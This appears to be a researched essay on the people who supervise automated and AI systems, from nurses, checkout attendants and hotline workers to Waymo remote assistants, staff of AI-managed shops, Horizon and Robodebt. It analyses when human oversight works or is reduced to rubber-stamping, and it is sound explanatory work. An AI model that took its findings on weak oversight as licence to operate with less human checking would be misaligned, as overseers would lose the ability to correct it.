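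Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimated that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to check every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. Kaiser Permanente replied that it tests its systems rigorously and leaves decisions to the care teams. These accounts can both be true, since a nurse may be free to decide that an alert is wrong but still have to spend time checking it.

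At UC Davis Health, also in California, nurses used their union to question a planned trial of the BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest that sends an alert when a patient's vital signs change. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative, requested a formal meeting, which the union's contract allowed. She felt that managers treated the nurses' questions as resistance to technology. The alerts were vague, and Beebe often followed them up and found nothing. After about a year the hospital dropped the device, saying that its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors. This explanation matches the nurses' complaint but does not prove that the complaint caused the decision.

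The newest systems in these hospitals are AI agents. At Mount Sinai in New York, one named Sofiya phones patients before a heart procedure to give instructions and answer questions, which nurses used to do. The laboratory's director credits it with saving more than 200 nursing hours in five months. Denash Forbes, a nurse there for 37 years, told the city council that nurses must still check Sofiya's work. The real saving is smaller if the 200 hours don't account for the time nurses spend checking.

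The *Scientific American* article shows how an officially advisory tool can acquire the force of an order. The software flags a patient, a protocol prescribes a response, and a senior colleague enforces the protocol. The article was published during a large nurses' strike in New York, and journalists are more likely to hear from nurses with a grievance, so it cannot show how often alerts lead to bad orders.

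### Checkout attendants and angry customers

Supermarket self-checkouts do not use machine learning, but researchers have studied at length the people whose job is to make them seem automatic. In Data & Society's *AI in Context* (2019), Alexandra Mateescu and Madeleine Elish report on interviews with cashiers, attendants and managers in the Los Angeles area. Lisa, an attendant at a large supermarket, watched either a row of four machines or a row of six, and hated working the row of six. Customers who got stuck often froze instead of asking for help, so she had to read their body language, work out what had confused them and walk over, often just to point at the "Credit" button. Meanwhile, other shoppers came up to ask questions, and she could not leave her post.

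One sales manager wanted the store's most experienced cashiers to attend the self-checkout machines, because an attendant also has to notice when somebody walks off without scanning an item. The machines often broke down and managers did not like to pay for a technician, so some attendants taught themselves to do repairs. Colleagues fetched Luis, a cashier in his 50s who had once repaired office equipment, to unjam the cash dispensers, although this was not in his job description. The machines' real maintenance costs were therefore hidden in a cashier's wages.

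A later system let customers scan goods in the aisles with a phone or a handheld device. When it failed, the screen showed a message that help was on the way, with the name of an employee who had "accepted" the request. This in effect committed the employee to help promptly, but the location data was imprecise, and staff had to find a shared device before they could see where the customer was. They therefore arrived late, often after the customer had lost patience and wandered off.

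Much of the work is calming customers down. *Pseudo-Automation* (2024), an interview study of self-checkout cashiers, calls this "relational patchwork" and argues that the machines change the kind of help staff must give but do not remove the need for it. Daniel Schneider, who surveys service workers, told Harvard Kennedy School that customers take out their frustration with the machines on the nearest worker, and that bullying and disrespect are more common in stores with self-checkout. Some of that difference may come from thin staffing, which often accompanies self-checkout and can also anger customers by making them wait. The Shift Project's *Please Wait, Help is on the Way* examines self-checkout and thin staffing together.

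*Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026) summarises a study by Fox and colleagues (2023), who observed and interviewed workers at two waste-handling sites. The researchers used the name "patchwork" for the human effort that fills the gap between what people claim for an AI system and what it does. This effort consists of constant calibration, troubleshooting and repair. When workers do it well, they hide both the system's faults and themselves. Their managers see a machine that works and may conclude that it needs fewer people.

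This makes it harder to rely on front-line staff to report problems, since the most helpful staff may produce the least evidence that anything is wrong. Managers can also distort the evidence. Mateescu and Elish found that stores had targets for the share of customers using self-checkout (30% at one store), and that staff steered shoppers towards the machines to meet those targets. Cashiers believed that managers also deliberately understaffed the ordinary tills. Under such a policy, heavy use of the machines is weak evidence that customers like them.

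Elish and Mateescu expected stores to follow the pattern in Elish's work on moral crumple zones and hold attendants liable for thefts at the machines they watched. But they found that retailers had generally accepted the losses as inevitable, though managers still saw attendants as important for limiting them. A company that already expects a machine to fail sometimes has less reason to blame someone for each failure.

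### Working for an AI manager

Most of these workplaces have a human manager at some level above the machine, but Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, has tested businesses managed by an AI agent. At Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, an agent named Luna, running on Anthropic's Claude models, handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) found human attendants greeting customers and restocking the shelves.

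The company's café in Stockholm opened in mid-April 2026 under Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that the baristas got their instructions through Slack, a workplace messaging service. Mona set up the electricity and internet, obtained permits for outdoor seating and advertised for staff. It was much worse at ordering, and bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas took sandwiches off the menu. By mid-May the café had sold $5,700 of food and drink and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget.

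Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributed the odd orders to the agent's limited context window, the amount of text a language model can take into account at once. When an old order dropped out of the window, Mona had no record of having placed it. The same limit could affect requests from staff. A barista might ask the agent to stop buying tomatoes and get a friendly promise, only for more to arrive the next month. People who work for an agent need a lasting record of their requests, such as a list of standing instructions that the software reads before every order.

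Luna had a similar lapse over a more serious matter, the dismissal of an employee in August 2026. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna acted only after a reminder about an attendance policy that it had written and then forgotten, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). That title overstates Luna's power, since it could only recommend the dismissal. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna gave repeated warnings before making the recommendation, which humans reviewed and carried out.

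Andon Labs also employs the shop's staff itself and guarantees their pay and legal protection (Fortune, 2026), which makes the shop a poor guide to what an ordinary employer might do. Staff who know that a sympathetic human company will protect them can safely ignore a silly instruction from the agent or complain about it. Both small businesses were demonstrations run by the firm that built their managers, and they show some ways the arrangement goes wrong but not how often it would.

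### What a low override rate leaves out

Researchers use records to find out how often staff depart from a machine's answer, since observation cannot settle this. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring program, which did not involve machine learning, to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined the help they could get. Clerks could change a profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. Clerks lacked time, feared trouble with their supervisors or believed the computer was objective.

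Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a person who has reported a violent partner will be attacked again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, the software assigns a risk level, and the officer may raise it. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the software's rating in about 95% of cases. Similarly, Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission.

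These figures may be evidence of rubber-stamping, but an override rate also depends on how often the machine is wrong. If *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that staff correct, and *f* the share of its correct answers that they wrongly change, then

override rate = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*.

One published number cannot determine three unknowns, so it can only set a limit. The table gives the largest share of the machine's errors that staff could have caught, on the generous assumption that they changed correct answers only after correcting every error.

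| If the machine is wrong in | Polish clerks (0.58% changed) | Spanish police (5% changed) | Claude Code users (7% refused) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of cases | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% of cases | 12% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% of cases | 6% | 50% | 70% |
| 20% of cases | 3% | 25% | 35% |

The Polish figure is strong evidence of poor supervision unless the program was extraordinarily accurate, which is hard to believe when it relied on a short questionnaire about people's lives. The other two figures are compatible with either excellent or very poor supervision. In VioGén, officers can raise a rating but not lower it, so they can correct the software only when it underestimates the danger.

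A high rate of disagreement is just as hard to interpret. At the score that turned a Sepsis Watch card red, only about one alert in five was correct, so a doctor who rejected four out of five red cards might have been doing the job perfectly. Agreeing with 95% of them would have meant treating many patients for sepsis they did not have. Duke expected frequent disagreement because it designed the tool to prompt a second look.

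Some corrections are never counted. A clerk who cannot change a result may still be able to change the answers that produced it. If a Polish clerk had re-entered a client's answers until a more suitable profile came up, the record would have shown an accepted recommendation. Approval rates can also become a worse measure of supervision as people find other ways to supervise. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%.

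The design of the screen affects the rate too. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend the next step in a migrant's case, which can concern deportation or the conditions of immigration bail. Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained the training materials, found that officials must write an explanation if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept it. An official who rejected 20 of 40 recommendations a day and took five minutes to explain each one would spend an hour and 40 minutes a day on explanations.

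The Home Office gave a different account to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator. The ICO quotes it as saying that IPIC follows fixed business rules, is "not trained" and makes no decisions, and that staff accept or reject each recommendation with no targets for either. The absence of targets matters because managers can use them to make disagreement nearly impossible, as reportedly happened at an American insurer where staff had to keep close to an algorithm's forecast. But rejecting a recommendation still takes extra work, because staff must give reasons. Those reasons are useful, since they can show managers which rules are faulty. The Home Office could keep that benefit and remove the slant towards acceptance by also asking for reasons for a random sample of acceptances. In August 2025, Privacy International complained to the ICO that IPIC and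 a related tool break privacy law, Computer Weekly reported.

### The hotline workers of Allegheny County

A software fault in Pennsylvania allowed a better study, one that could compare what staff did when the machine was right with what they did when it was wrong. Since 2016, workers on Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline have seen a score from 1 to 20 when somebody reports a child at risk. The score is calculated from county records and helps them decide whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending an investigator. For a time the software miscalculated some of its inputs, so some of the scores they saw were wrong.

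De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen. The tool changed what workers decided, but they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

Under that last condition, the worker could not overrule the tool alone and had to ask, much like the hotel clerk. But the worker's request went to a supervisor in the same service, who understood the work and could say yes. The worker had also heard the caller describe what was happening to the child, whereas the tool scored the family's records without taking the allegation into account. In most of the laboratory experiments, by contrast, people had worked from much the same facts as the algorithm.

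The workers could resist a wrong score and protect one family at a time without realising that the software had a fault. Similarly, the physicians in the heart-sound trial disagreed with a failing AI but did not report that it was failing. Measuring the pattern required an analysis of the records.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, examined four years of the hotline's decisions and interviewed the workers. The gap between the rates at which the county screened in Black and white children was 9% with the workers' decisions, and would have been 20% if the county had followed the algorithm alone. Workers said they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for what the tool could not take into account. In Green and Chen's experiment, by contrast, laypeople's changes to a risk score introduced racial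 bias. The workers' training, experience and richer information may all help explain the difference.

The 20% is a calculation of what would have happened if the algorithm had decided alone, which the county never allowed. A smaller gap also doesn't necessarily mean more accurate decisions, and Cheng and colleagues' results on accuracy were more mixed. Still, the Associated Press reported in 2022 that the hotline's workers disagreed with the tool about a third of the time, more than 50 times the rate of the Polish clerks. Both groups saw a computer score and had a formal right to question it. The Polish clerks had little time and were afraid of their supervisors, while in Allegheny the supervisor was the person who could approve the change.

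## Robotaxi remote assistants, who advise a car they cannot drive

Robotaxis carry passengers without a driver and send questions to workers who may be thousands of miles away. Companies call the job of answering them remote assistance. The worker cannot steer or brake, and the driving software decides whether to follow the answer. Unlike nurses and cashiers, who have to notice a problem before they can ask anyone to fix it, remote assistants are contacted by the car. Theirs is one of the best-documented request-only roles, because a US senator, two federal agencies and a California regulator have all pressed companies for details since late 2025.

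### From the car to the worker and back

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies that operate self-driving vehicles, and his office later published their replies. The reply from Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, gives the industry's definition of a remote assistant as someone who provides information or advice, while the driving system alone determines whether and how to act on it safely (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*).

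Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, says in its letter that a request begins when a car encounters something ambiguous. The software sends a question to a pool of assistants, and the system assigns it to someone certified for that type of question. The assistant studies the scene and replies, on average within seconds. The software checks the reply against current conditions, then uses or rejects it. The assistant returns to the pool, and their next question may come from a different car. Zoox, another robotaxi company, says its assistants can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up and can see the car's planned actions.

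The cars' questions range from trivial ones, such as whether a passenger has left the car dirty, to how to get around an obstacle. At Motional, the car stops, sends a plan and waits for the assistant to approve it or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get past a blocked pick-up area. Waymo's cars keep making their own decisions while they wait for an answer, and the company says they resolve the vast majority of questions before anyone responds. They can also delay following advice. In one of Waymo's examples, a car waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to ride into that path.

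Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Half work in Arizona and Michigan and half in two cities in the Philippines. They do not watch the cars between requests, so they never see a mistake that the software makes without requesting advice.

Emergencies go to a separate Event Response Team, made up of Waymo's most experienced assistants, all in the United States. They deal with collisions, talk to the police and arrange towing. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), an assistant in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb. The assistant needed no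 authority over the system to call 911.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, which are folding stop signs, were out. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used video to reconstruct what happened next. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for the bus. Three ordinary cars drove past the bus, and the Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, but there was no crash.

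This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (March 2026). The board does not appear to have published a final report by early December 2026, so the probable cause is still undetermined.

The assistant could not drive the car but could set it moving. In the terms of *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, the car had made a real query, because the answer could change what happened next. Remote assistants therefore have some of the causal power that the hotel clerk may lack, and an honest mistake in using it can be dangerous.

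All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would reject unsafe advice. His office cites the Austin incident as a reason for doubt, and it is a good one, but the cyclist example suggests that the safeguard works for some kinds of advice and not others. The car can check a suggested path for cyclists, but it has much less to check against when an assistant says that a bus's signals are off, because it asks for help only when its own reading is uncertain. The lane past the bus may also have been clear, in which case a collision check would have found nothing wrong.

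Some invented numbers show how much one answer can matter. Suppose the software put the chance that the signals were active at 90%, and assistants answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals were active would be

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8%.

The software would go from rating it quite likely that the car should wait to rating it quite unlikely. But an 8% chance of being wrong is far too high when children are boarding and waiting would cause only a short delay. If a second assistant also answered "No", the chance would fall to about 0.1%, provided the two made their mistakes independently. They might not if both were looking at the same unclear picture. Still, asking two people before passing a school bus would take little extra effort.

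Markey's office also asked whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. Neither seems likely to explain the mistake. The assistant worked in Michigan, where Waymo's typical transmission delay is 150 milliseconds, and the bus had been standing long enough for four other cars to pass it. The assistant may have misread the picture or hurried. Waymo judges its assistants on how quickly they handle requests as well as on correctness, and it suspends the certification of anyone who makes a mistake until they have had more training. Retraining may improve that person's work, but it does not change how the screen shows a bus or how the car responds to a wrong answer. Aurora says it investigates what caused an assistant's error and may change its tools or procedures as a result.

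Waymo's cars had passed school buses before without any known prompting from a human. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car-safety regulator, Waymo attributed these incidents to software released on 20 August 2025. Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus drove on because the software classed them as possibly blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo knew of 12 resulting traffic citations, and it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

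The January incident came after that repair. This time the car stopped and asked for help, as a cautious designer would want, but the remote assistant gave the wrong answer. Five human-driven cars also passed the bus, so a human driver would not necessarily have done better.

### What the companies would not say

Senator Edward J. Markey, whose office published *Remote Back Seat Operators* on 31 March 2026, wants federal rules for remote assistance. The report gives the least favourable reading of most of what the companies told him, but it draws mainly on their own replies.

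Its most important finding is that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Waymo replied that the figures would reveal its engineering progress to competitors, and that the raw number of requests means little because the software resolves most of them alone. May Mobility said that companies measure this differently, so the figures could mislead. Both objections to raw counts are reasonable, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the car's driving plan, and that figure would address much of Waymo's objection.

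Waymo's published figures can be used to calculate a rough upper limit on the time assistants spend helping the cars. With 70 assistants on duty at any time, they work about 42 million seconds a week, while the cars complete 400,000 paid trips and drive 4 million miles. That is an average of at most 106 seconds per trip, or just under 11 seconds per mile. The true figure must be lower, since assistants also wait between requests and deal with collisions. This is far too little time for them to be secretly driving the cars, as some people suspect, but it would be enough to answer several questions on every trip.

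Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and that this share has since fallen to about 6%. The drop suggests that the software got better at handling obstacles, though it doesn't show whether the total number of questions fell. Motional also says that plans its assistants have reviewed can become training data, so an assistant who cannot change the current software may still influence a later version, for better or worse.

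Waymo was the only company with assistants overseas. Those in the Philippines need a Philippine driving licence, not an American one, and Waymo says it trains them in the road rules of the places its cars serve. Markey's office considers this inadequate. Testing assistants on American road rules is a reasonable demand, but it probably would not have prevented the mistake in Austin, which an assistant in the United States made.

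Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the real issue is whether the car and the assistant are acceptably safe together. Waymo's best evidence is its crash record. Waymo says that over 127 million miles, its cars were involved in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. That record includes the effect of any help the assistants gave. But crash figures don't count a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone, so a company can have a good crash record while its cars keep making this kind of error.

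### The case against driving by remote control

Six of the seven companies do not let remote assistants steer or brake the car, though direct control may seem safer when an assistant cannot be sure that the car will follow good advice. Waymo's stated reason is latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the assistant. The table combines the companies' letters with figures they later gave to Markey's office.

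| Company | Can assistants drive the vehicle? | Where they work | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad |
| Tesla | As a last resort, up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not given |
| Zoox | No | United States | 333 at worst |
| Aurora | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
| Motional | No | Nevada | 300 from the car, 80 to the car |
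| May Mobility | No | Michigan | 100–140, 500 at worst |
| Nuro | No | United States | 200 |

A car travelling at 30 mph covers 13.4 metres a second. If the connection to a remote driver had a delay of 250 milliseconds in each direction, the car would travel 3.35 metres before the driver saw a hazard and another 3.35 metres before the command to brake arrived. This would add 6.7 metres to the stopping distance, on top of the distance covered while the driver reacted. If the connection failed, the car would have no driver.

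The same delay matters much less for advice. A quarter of a second makes little difference when a car is stationary and its assistant needs several seconds to look at the scene. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no study has established a dangerous limit for remote assistance. When the office warns that every millisecond counts if a car suddenly needs guidance, it overlooks the companies' main argument, which is that the car must handle sudden danger by itself because consulting a person would take too long.

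Aurora also cites security. Its trucks do not accept remote steering, braking or acceleration, so an intruder who got into the assistance system could not drive one. Most employers have weaker reasons to withhold authority. The hotel's agent, for example, could restore a booking at the clerk's command without endangering anyone's life, even over a slow connection.

Tesla makes an exception for cars stuck in a bad place. Its assistants may take control if every other option has failed, but only from a standstill or near-standstill and only once the software grants them access. Tesla says this lets staff move a vehicle without waiting for somebody to reach it. At 10 mph, a delay of 250 milliseconds each way would add about 2.2 metres to the stopping distance, which is tolerable if the assistant is careful. The practice seems sensible if it is as rare as Tesla says, but the company did not say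 how often its staff use it.

Waymo has a more limited tool for a car that has stopped beside the hard shoulder of a fast road. A member of the Event Response Team can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. "Advice, not control" therefore accurately describes Waymo's daily practice, although the company has prepared for a situation where advice would not be enough.

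### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross, and they wait for the answer. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported few problems during the first hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual level, and assistants took longer to answer. Some cars stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

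Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. Waymo objects that some of these stops had other causes, including ordinary traffic. In more than 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, but people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand.

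One assistant can serve 43 cars only if the cars need help at different times, and the power cut gave hundreds of them the same question at once. Suppose 600 cars are in a blackout area, each answer takes an assistant 20 seconds, and 70 assistants do nothing else. Together they can give 210 answers a minute. If each car drives for five minutes between questions, they can easily keep up. But if each car reaches another dark junction after one minute, the average wait, including the time taken to answer, rises to

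600/210 − 1 ≈ 1.9 minutes.

In this example, each car gets an answer about every 2.9 minutes and spends one of those minutes driving. If only 35 assistants were free, the wait would be about 4.7 minutes. The real situation could easily have been worse, since the assistants also served other cities and the stationary cars got in each other's way.

Requesting confirmation from a human is cautious for one car, but hundreds of cars doing it can block a city. Since the power cut, Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that its cars send fewer of them. The second change makes the assistants' workload manageable by removing some of their checks, so its safety depends on how well the cars handle dark junctions alone. Zoox says it monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, brings in more of them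 or takes cars out of service. Waymo told the commission that the power cut had not revealed a safety or reliability problem that called for new rules.

### What Washington has done

Overseas assistants drew attention from politicians in both parties. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer revealed the Philippine operation at a Senate hearing on 4 February. On 16 February, Republican Representative Buddy Carter urged the Transportation Department to investigate, in a letter published by his office (Office of Representative Buddy Carter, 2026). In March, Markey asked NHTSA to investigate as well. His report found no federal standards for remote assistance, but Zoox says its training follows a California rule, and Nuro says the state reviews its California-based assistants before adding them to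 the company's permits.

Federal officials have since concentrated on how the cars behave. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was developing new safety requirements for driverless cars on the road. The Transportation Department also urged companies to keep their vehicles out of the way of police, fire engines and ambulances, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. Lockridge's *What DOT’s AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (2026) describes the department's September strategy, which included plans for federal safety standards.

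San Francisco took its complaints to Washington in July. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) mentions the power cut and traffic jams on 4 July. City leaders supported the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, a bill from Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat. Supporters say the bill would set national standards to keep driverless cars from getting in the way of emergency operations, according to *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026).

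Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* describes another federal proposal, from June 2026, to stop requiring a brake pedal in highly automated cars. Without ordinary controls, police officers might find it harder to move a stuck car by hand, as emergency workers did in San Francisco, and more would depend on a remote assistant responding to the car's requests for guidance.

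Waymo's driving around school buses remains under investigation. Before the 2025 recall, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, had asked Waymo whether it would stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the Austin school district had requested after 19 incidents. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall repair had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. The inquiry will also look for the causes of these later incidents. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March. If NHTSA publishes how many of the later incidents followed an answer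 from a remote assistant, that would help show whether the "No" from Michigan was an isolated mistake.

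## Official inquiries and lawsuits over systems staff could not correct

The Austin school bus incident resulted from one answer by one assistant, and investigators soon had video of it. Other automated systems have done harm for years while the people working with them complained. Unlike researchers who interview nurses or cashiers, public inquiries and courts can force an organisation to hand over e-mails, manuals and personnel records about such a failure.

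Two of the three cases below, the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting system and Australia's Robodebt, involved software that followed fixed rules, not AI. The third concerns nH Predict, an algorithm that forecasts how long patients will need care. No court has decided the lawsuit about it, so its main claims are still allegations.

### The Post Office and Horizon

The Post Office began installing its Horizon software in branches in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters run most of these branches. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. If the branch had less, the difference was a shortfall, but software faults could produce a shortfall when no money was missing. At a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, in 2015, a screen failed to close after someone recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash, and each further key press recorded the delivery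 again. Horizon counted £32,000, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

A subpostmaster could count the cash and print a list of the branch's transactions, but could not examine the Horizon software or the fuller records held by its supplier, Fujitsu. Horizon had no button for disputing a figure. At the end of an accounting period, the subpostmaster could make up a shortfall or accept it as a debt to settle later. Anyone who disagreed had to telephone a helpline, and Horizon itself kept no record of the dispute.

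Fujitsu's staff had the access that subpostmasters lacked. In December 2019, in *Bates v Post Office*, the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled that Fujitsu's staff could insert, change or delete a branch's data remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had denied this for years. The software's faults were enough to create the shortfalls, so the ruling does not mean that Fujitsu's staff caused them by tampering. But the accounts were not purely the subpostmaster's own work, and the Post Office had been using them in court as if they were.

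Most complaints had no effect. Many subpostmasters remembered helpline staff telling them that nobody else was having such problems. The Post Office treated a shortfall as the branch's debt unless the subpostmaster could explain it, which was close to impossible without Fujitsu's records. It also brought many of the prosecutions itself. Courts in England presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not, and subpostmasters couldn't get that evidence.

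According to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, faulty Horizon data led to the wrongful conviction of about 1,000 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015, or more than one a week. A single subpostmaster who blamed the computer might have been lying, but the Post Office had good reason to check the software when so many previously trusted people were accused of theft after it installed Horizon.

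Subpostmasters first covered the shortfalls themselves, from savings or loans, and some lost their businesses or went to prison. The High Court case ended in a settlement of £57.75 million for 555 claimants, most of which went on legal and funding costs. Later schemes have been far larger. In the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, its chair, Nigel Railton, put the total at over £1.2 billion for 9,100 people, or about £132,000 each. The money comes mainly from taxpayers, because the government owns the Post Office. In its *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025), the Department for Business and Trade accepted a recommendation to explain publicly what "full and fair" redress means. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, wanted redress to match what a claimant would win in a civil court.

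Beyond the financial harm, Williams reported that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide and that there was a "real possibility" that 13 had killed themselves because of what happened to them.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) held 226 days of hearings and took oral evidence from 298 witnesses. Its first volume, published in July 2025, deals with the human impact and redress. Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”* reports that Williams was satisfied that senior employees, and some less senior ones, "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors. This leaves open whether they concealed the problem or failed to ask about it, but in either case the Post Office can't claim that it was undiscoverable.

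The inquiry will address who knew what, and when, in a later part of its work. *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) lists the knowledge of Post Office and Fujitsu executives as a separate theme, along with the prosecutions and the Post Office's culture. In mid-2026 the news site Post Office Scandal reported in *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* that the rest of the report would appear in September at the earliest and probably later. The police were waiting for it before recommending any criminal charges.

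### Robodebt

Australia pays unemployment and other benefits every fortnight, and the amount depends on what a person earned that fortnight. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government ran a scheme, known as Robodebt, to find people it had overpaid. Software compared the earnings people had reported with their annual income in tax office records. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply payslips, the scheme divided the annual figure evenly across the year and calculated a debt from the average.

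To see why this goes wrong, take someone who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the second half. The annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. Suppose, as a simplified version of the rules, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. The software would then conclude that the person should have received less in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, and would calculate a debt of

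13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$5,525.

The person reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings, which people who need unemployment benefits for part of a year seldom have.

Compliance officers at the Department of Human Services could often see the problem because the file showed what the person had reported for each fortnight. Officers had previously asked employers for payroll records when the figures did not match. Under Robodebt, officers no longer did most of that work, and recipients had to find payslips themselves, sometimes from jobs held years before. Staff were told to send people back to the online system instead of working through the figures with them. In a letter made public in January 2017, an anonymous compliance officer alleged that staff could not fix obvious mistakes unless the recipient noticed them first.

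If the letter was accurate, the officers' position was odder than the hotel clerk's. They had the information and the means to correct at least some debts, but they had to wait for a member of the public to ask, and that person usually understood the calculation less well than the officers did.

*Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes the reservations of Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the compliance branch, who worried in 2014 about the lack of testing. Lawyers at another department advised the same year that averaging did not fit the law. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, later told the robodebt Royal Commission that she had warned senior officials the scheme was raising wrong debts. Other public servants, whom the commission did not name, told it that they had felt silenced when they raised concerns, and some left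 the public service.

Recipients could also appeal to a tribunal. In 2017 one of its members, Terry Carney, began ruling that income averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal against these unpublished rulings and kept averaging other people's incomes. The tribunal could therefore overturn one person's debt but could not change the system that calculated everyone else's.

According to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of about A$2,000 each. It conceded in court in 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and The New Daily reports that it settled with the victims for A$1.2 billion in 2020. Most of that sum was refunds and cancelled debts, not compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The scheme was meant to save taxpayers billions but cost them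 a great deal, and the people who approved it lost far less than the recipients did.

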